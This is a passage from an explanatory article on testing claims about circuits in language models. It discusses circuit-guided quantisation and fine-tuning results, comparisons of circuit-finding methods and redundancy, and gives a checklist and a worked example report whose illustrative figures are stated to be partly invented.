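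Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, gave a different result. Seth and colleagues used each ranking to decide which components should keep more precision. The accuracy kept correlated at only 0.23 with faithfulness under patching, but at 0.73 with faithfulness under zero ablation (p = 0.031). They suggest that zero ablation is closer than patching to the error that quantisation causes. However, the comparison covers nine ranking methods, and the p-value narrowly misses the threshold of 0.025 that corrects for testing two correlations.

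### Fine-tuning only the circuit

Seth and colleagues also trained only the top-ranked 30% of components on BoolQ and froze the rest. The best circuit-based choice reached 69.7% accuracy, and a random choice of the same size reached 66.7%. With 300 test questions, that three-point gap is well within random variation. Across 16 combinations of ranking method and model, the average advantage of the chosen components over random ones was −0.001. Training either the chosen or the random components damaged the model's general predictions less than training every weight, so the benefit came from freezing most of the model, not from the choice of components.

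Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned it on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on another, and compared training the whole model, 800 weight matrices from the target task's circuit, or 800 random matrices. Both restricted versions beat full training on arithmetic, but training the circuit's matrices was not substantially better than training random ones. Across nine circuit sizes, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with circuit components and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones.

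They attribute this to changes in the circuit during training. Different edges came to have large effects, especially edges involving attention, even on tasks the model had already mastered. Choosing components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked much better. This fits their explanation, but it isn't a practical method because it requires the result of the training it is supposed to guide. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to estimate future importance from the weights before fine-tuning, and reports better results than with localisation based on current importance alone.

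A negative result of this kind doesn't refute a claim about how the current model works. A positive result can also mislead. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of finding the circuit:

| Task | Method | Target accuracy | Accuracy on the other task | Circuit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | EAP | 0.73 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| Arithmetic | ACDC | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| Arithmetic | Edge pruning | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
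| Pronoun gender | EAP | 0.91 | 0.28 | 3.27 |
| Pronoun gender | ACDC | 0.88 | 0.25 | 4.66 |
| Pronoun gender | Edge pruning | 0.84 | 0.30 | 3.69 |

Circuit distance is the total change in the edges' effects during training. The paper concludes that EAP is much better, and suggests that it suits fine-tuning because both use gradients. But EAP's lead is clearest in circuit distance, since edge pruning has slightly higher target accuracy on arithmetic and, for pronouns, better accuracy on the other task.

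The explanation is plausible. Suppose a component computes a = Wx, where x is its input and W its weights. EAP scores the component with

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

and fine-tuning changes its weights in proportion to

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂a) xᵀ

where m is the task measure and L is the training loss. If m and L reward the same answers, a component to which the output is sensitive tends to get both a high score and a large update. Fine-tuning could then favour EAP even if another method had found the mechanism more accurately.

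Chen and colleagues did not test whether EAP succeeds because it and the weight updates both use the gradient. Their wider comparison includes methods that update the weights without gradient descent, but it pairs each way of choosing components with its own way of changing them. A proper test would combine each way of choosing components with both gradient-based and gradient-free updates. If EAP does best only with gradient-based updates, its success comes from the shared gradient.

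### How to read disagreement

When checks disagree, the combination of results often suggests what to test next:

| High | Low | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Necessity | Redundancy | Ablate the circuit and search the rest of the model |
| Necessity | Task specificity | Shared machinery | Use smaller units and milder ablations |
| Score on a null baseline | Score on a known circuit | Faulty metric | Change the metric before judging the claim |
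| Score on the original prompts | Score on new variants | Claim too broad | Search within each variant |
| Score on known circuits | Advantage over null baselines, success of predictions | False claim | Repeat on new prompts, then reject the claim |

Redundancy can make two correct analyses look contradictory, as with the two circuits for "exclusive or" in the toy network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits each come close to the full model's accuracy but share few edges.

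Redundancy also affects rankings. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) studied features from cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLP layers' computations with sparse features that can write to several later layers. Ablating these features one at a time usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect, so a ranking by ablation had to order the rest at random. Attribution scores could still rank those remaining features, but disagreement between the two methods about them is uninformative because their ablation order is arbitrary.

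Attribution isn't always the better guide, though. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that redundancy between layers can invert gradient-based rankings in four-layer transformers trained to sort or reverse sequences, so that components important for generalisation get low scores. Ablating groups of components can settle such cases, since it can remove a component and its backups together.

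Testing a metric on a known mechanism can show that the metric is at fault. *What Would Falsify It?* first established that a concentrated pathway runs from a cue to the model's answer. It then rescored that pathway over the whole output sequence instead of a single position, and the score no longer localised it. A low whole-sequence score is therefore not evidence that a pathway is missing. If the researchers had used this score only on the disputed mechanism, they could have mistaken the metric's failure for a refutation.

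### A checklist

The checks are most useful in this order, because a failure at one step can make the later ones meaningless:

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the behaviour, the prompts and the units, and say what result would refute it.
2. Fix the task measure, ablation, circuit sizes, summary and pass mark.
3. Try the metric on models with known circuits and on models where the circuit is absent.
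4. Measure faithfulness, necessity and task specificity. For a claim of concentration, report the whole list of effects as well as the score.
5. Compare the result with random circuits of the same size and with components that narrowly missed the cut-off.
6. Repeat the search over prompts and the training over seeds, and report intervals for each.
7. Change the ablation and the units, and see whether the conclusion survives.
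8. List the five choices behind every further check, and include at least one check that shares no more than one of them with the score.
9. Test new prompt variants and predict something about the intact model before looking.
10. If the circuit is meant to guide editing or training, compare it with random components and with a method that does not use circuits.
11. Narrow or reject the claim where the results disagree with it.

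Step 8 doesn't require a large experiment. Recording how the intact model behaves on a few hundred new prompts often takes less compute than another circuit search.

### A model report for the eight-head example

In the earlier example, the single-head effects were 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Suppose the task is IOI, head 8 is a backup that contributes 0.30 once heads 1, 2 and 3 are all removed, and the other effects are additive. The results for necessity, faithfulness and the 56 possible three-head circuits follow from these assumptions, and the remaining results are invented.

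**Claim:** heads 1, 2 and 3 produce the model's preference for the correct name in active sentences.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | Logit difference, mean ablation, three heads, faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.15 |
| Known circuits | The metric ranked the true circuit first in 9 of 10 compiled models |
| Concentration | Top-3 share 0.90, Gini coefficient 0.675 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 |
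| All 56 three-head circuits | Average 0.41, second best 0.84 |
| Necessity | 0.60, or 0.90 if head 8 is ablated too |
| Task specificity | Average damage to three other tasks 0.07, so net is 0.53 |
| Ten retrained models | Average top-3 share 0.88, 95% interval 0.84 to 0.92 |
| New prompts | Faithfulness 0.88 with new names, 0.35 in passive sentences |
| Prediction for the intact model | Predicted error on 78 of 100 new prompts, and on 12 of 100 matched controls |
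| Fine-tuning | Accuracy 0.81 with heads 1 to 3, 0.80 with three random heads |

In active sentences, heads 1, 2 and 3 are enough to produce 90% of the logit difference. Ablating them removes only 60% of it, because head 8 partly replaces them. The second-best circuit, with head 4 in place of head 3, reaches 0.84, so the evidence for including head 3 is weaker than for heads 1 and 2. The circuit does not explain passive sentences, and the fine-tuning result does not support training these heads rather than others.
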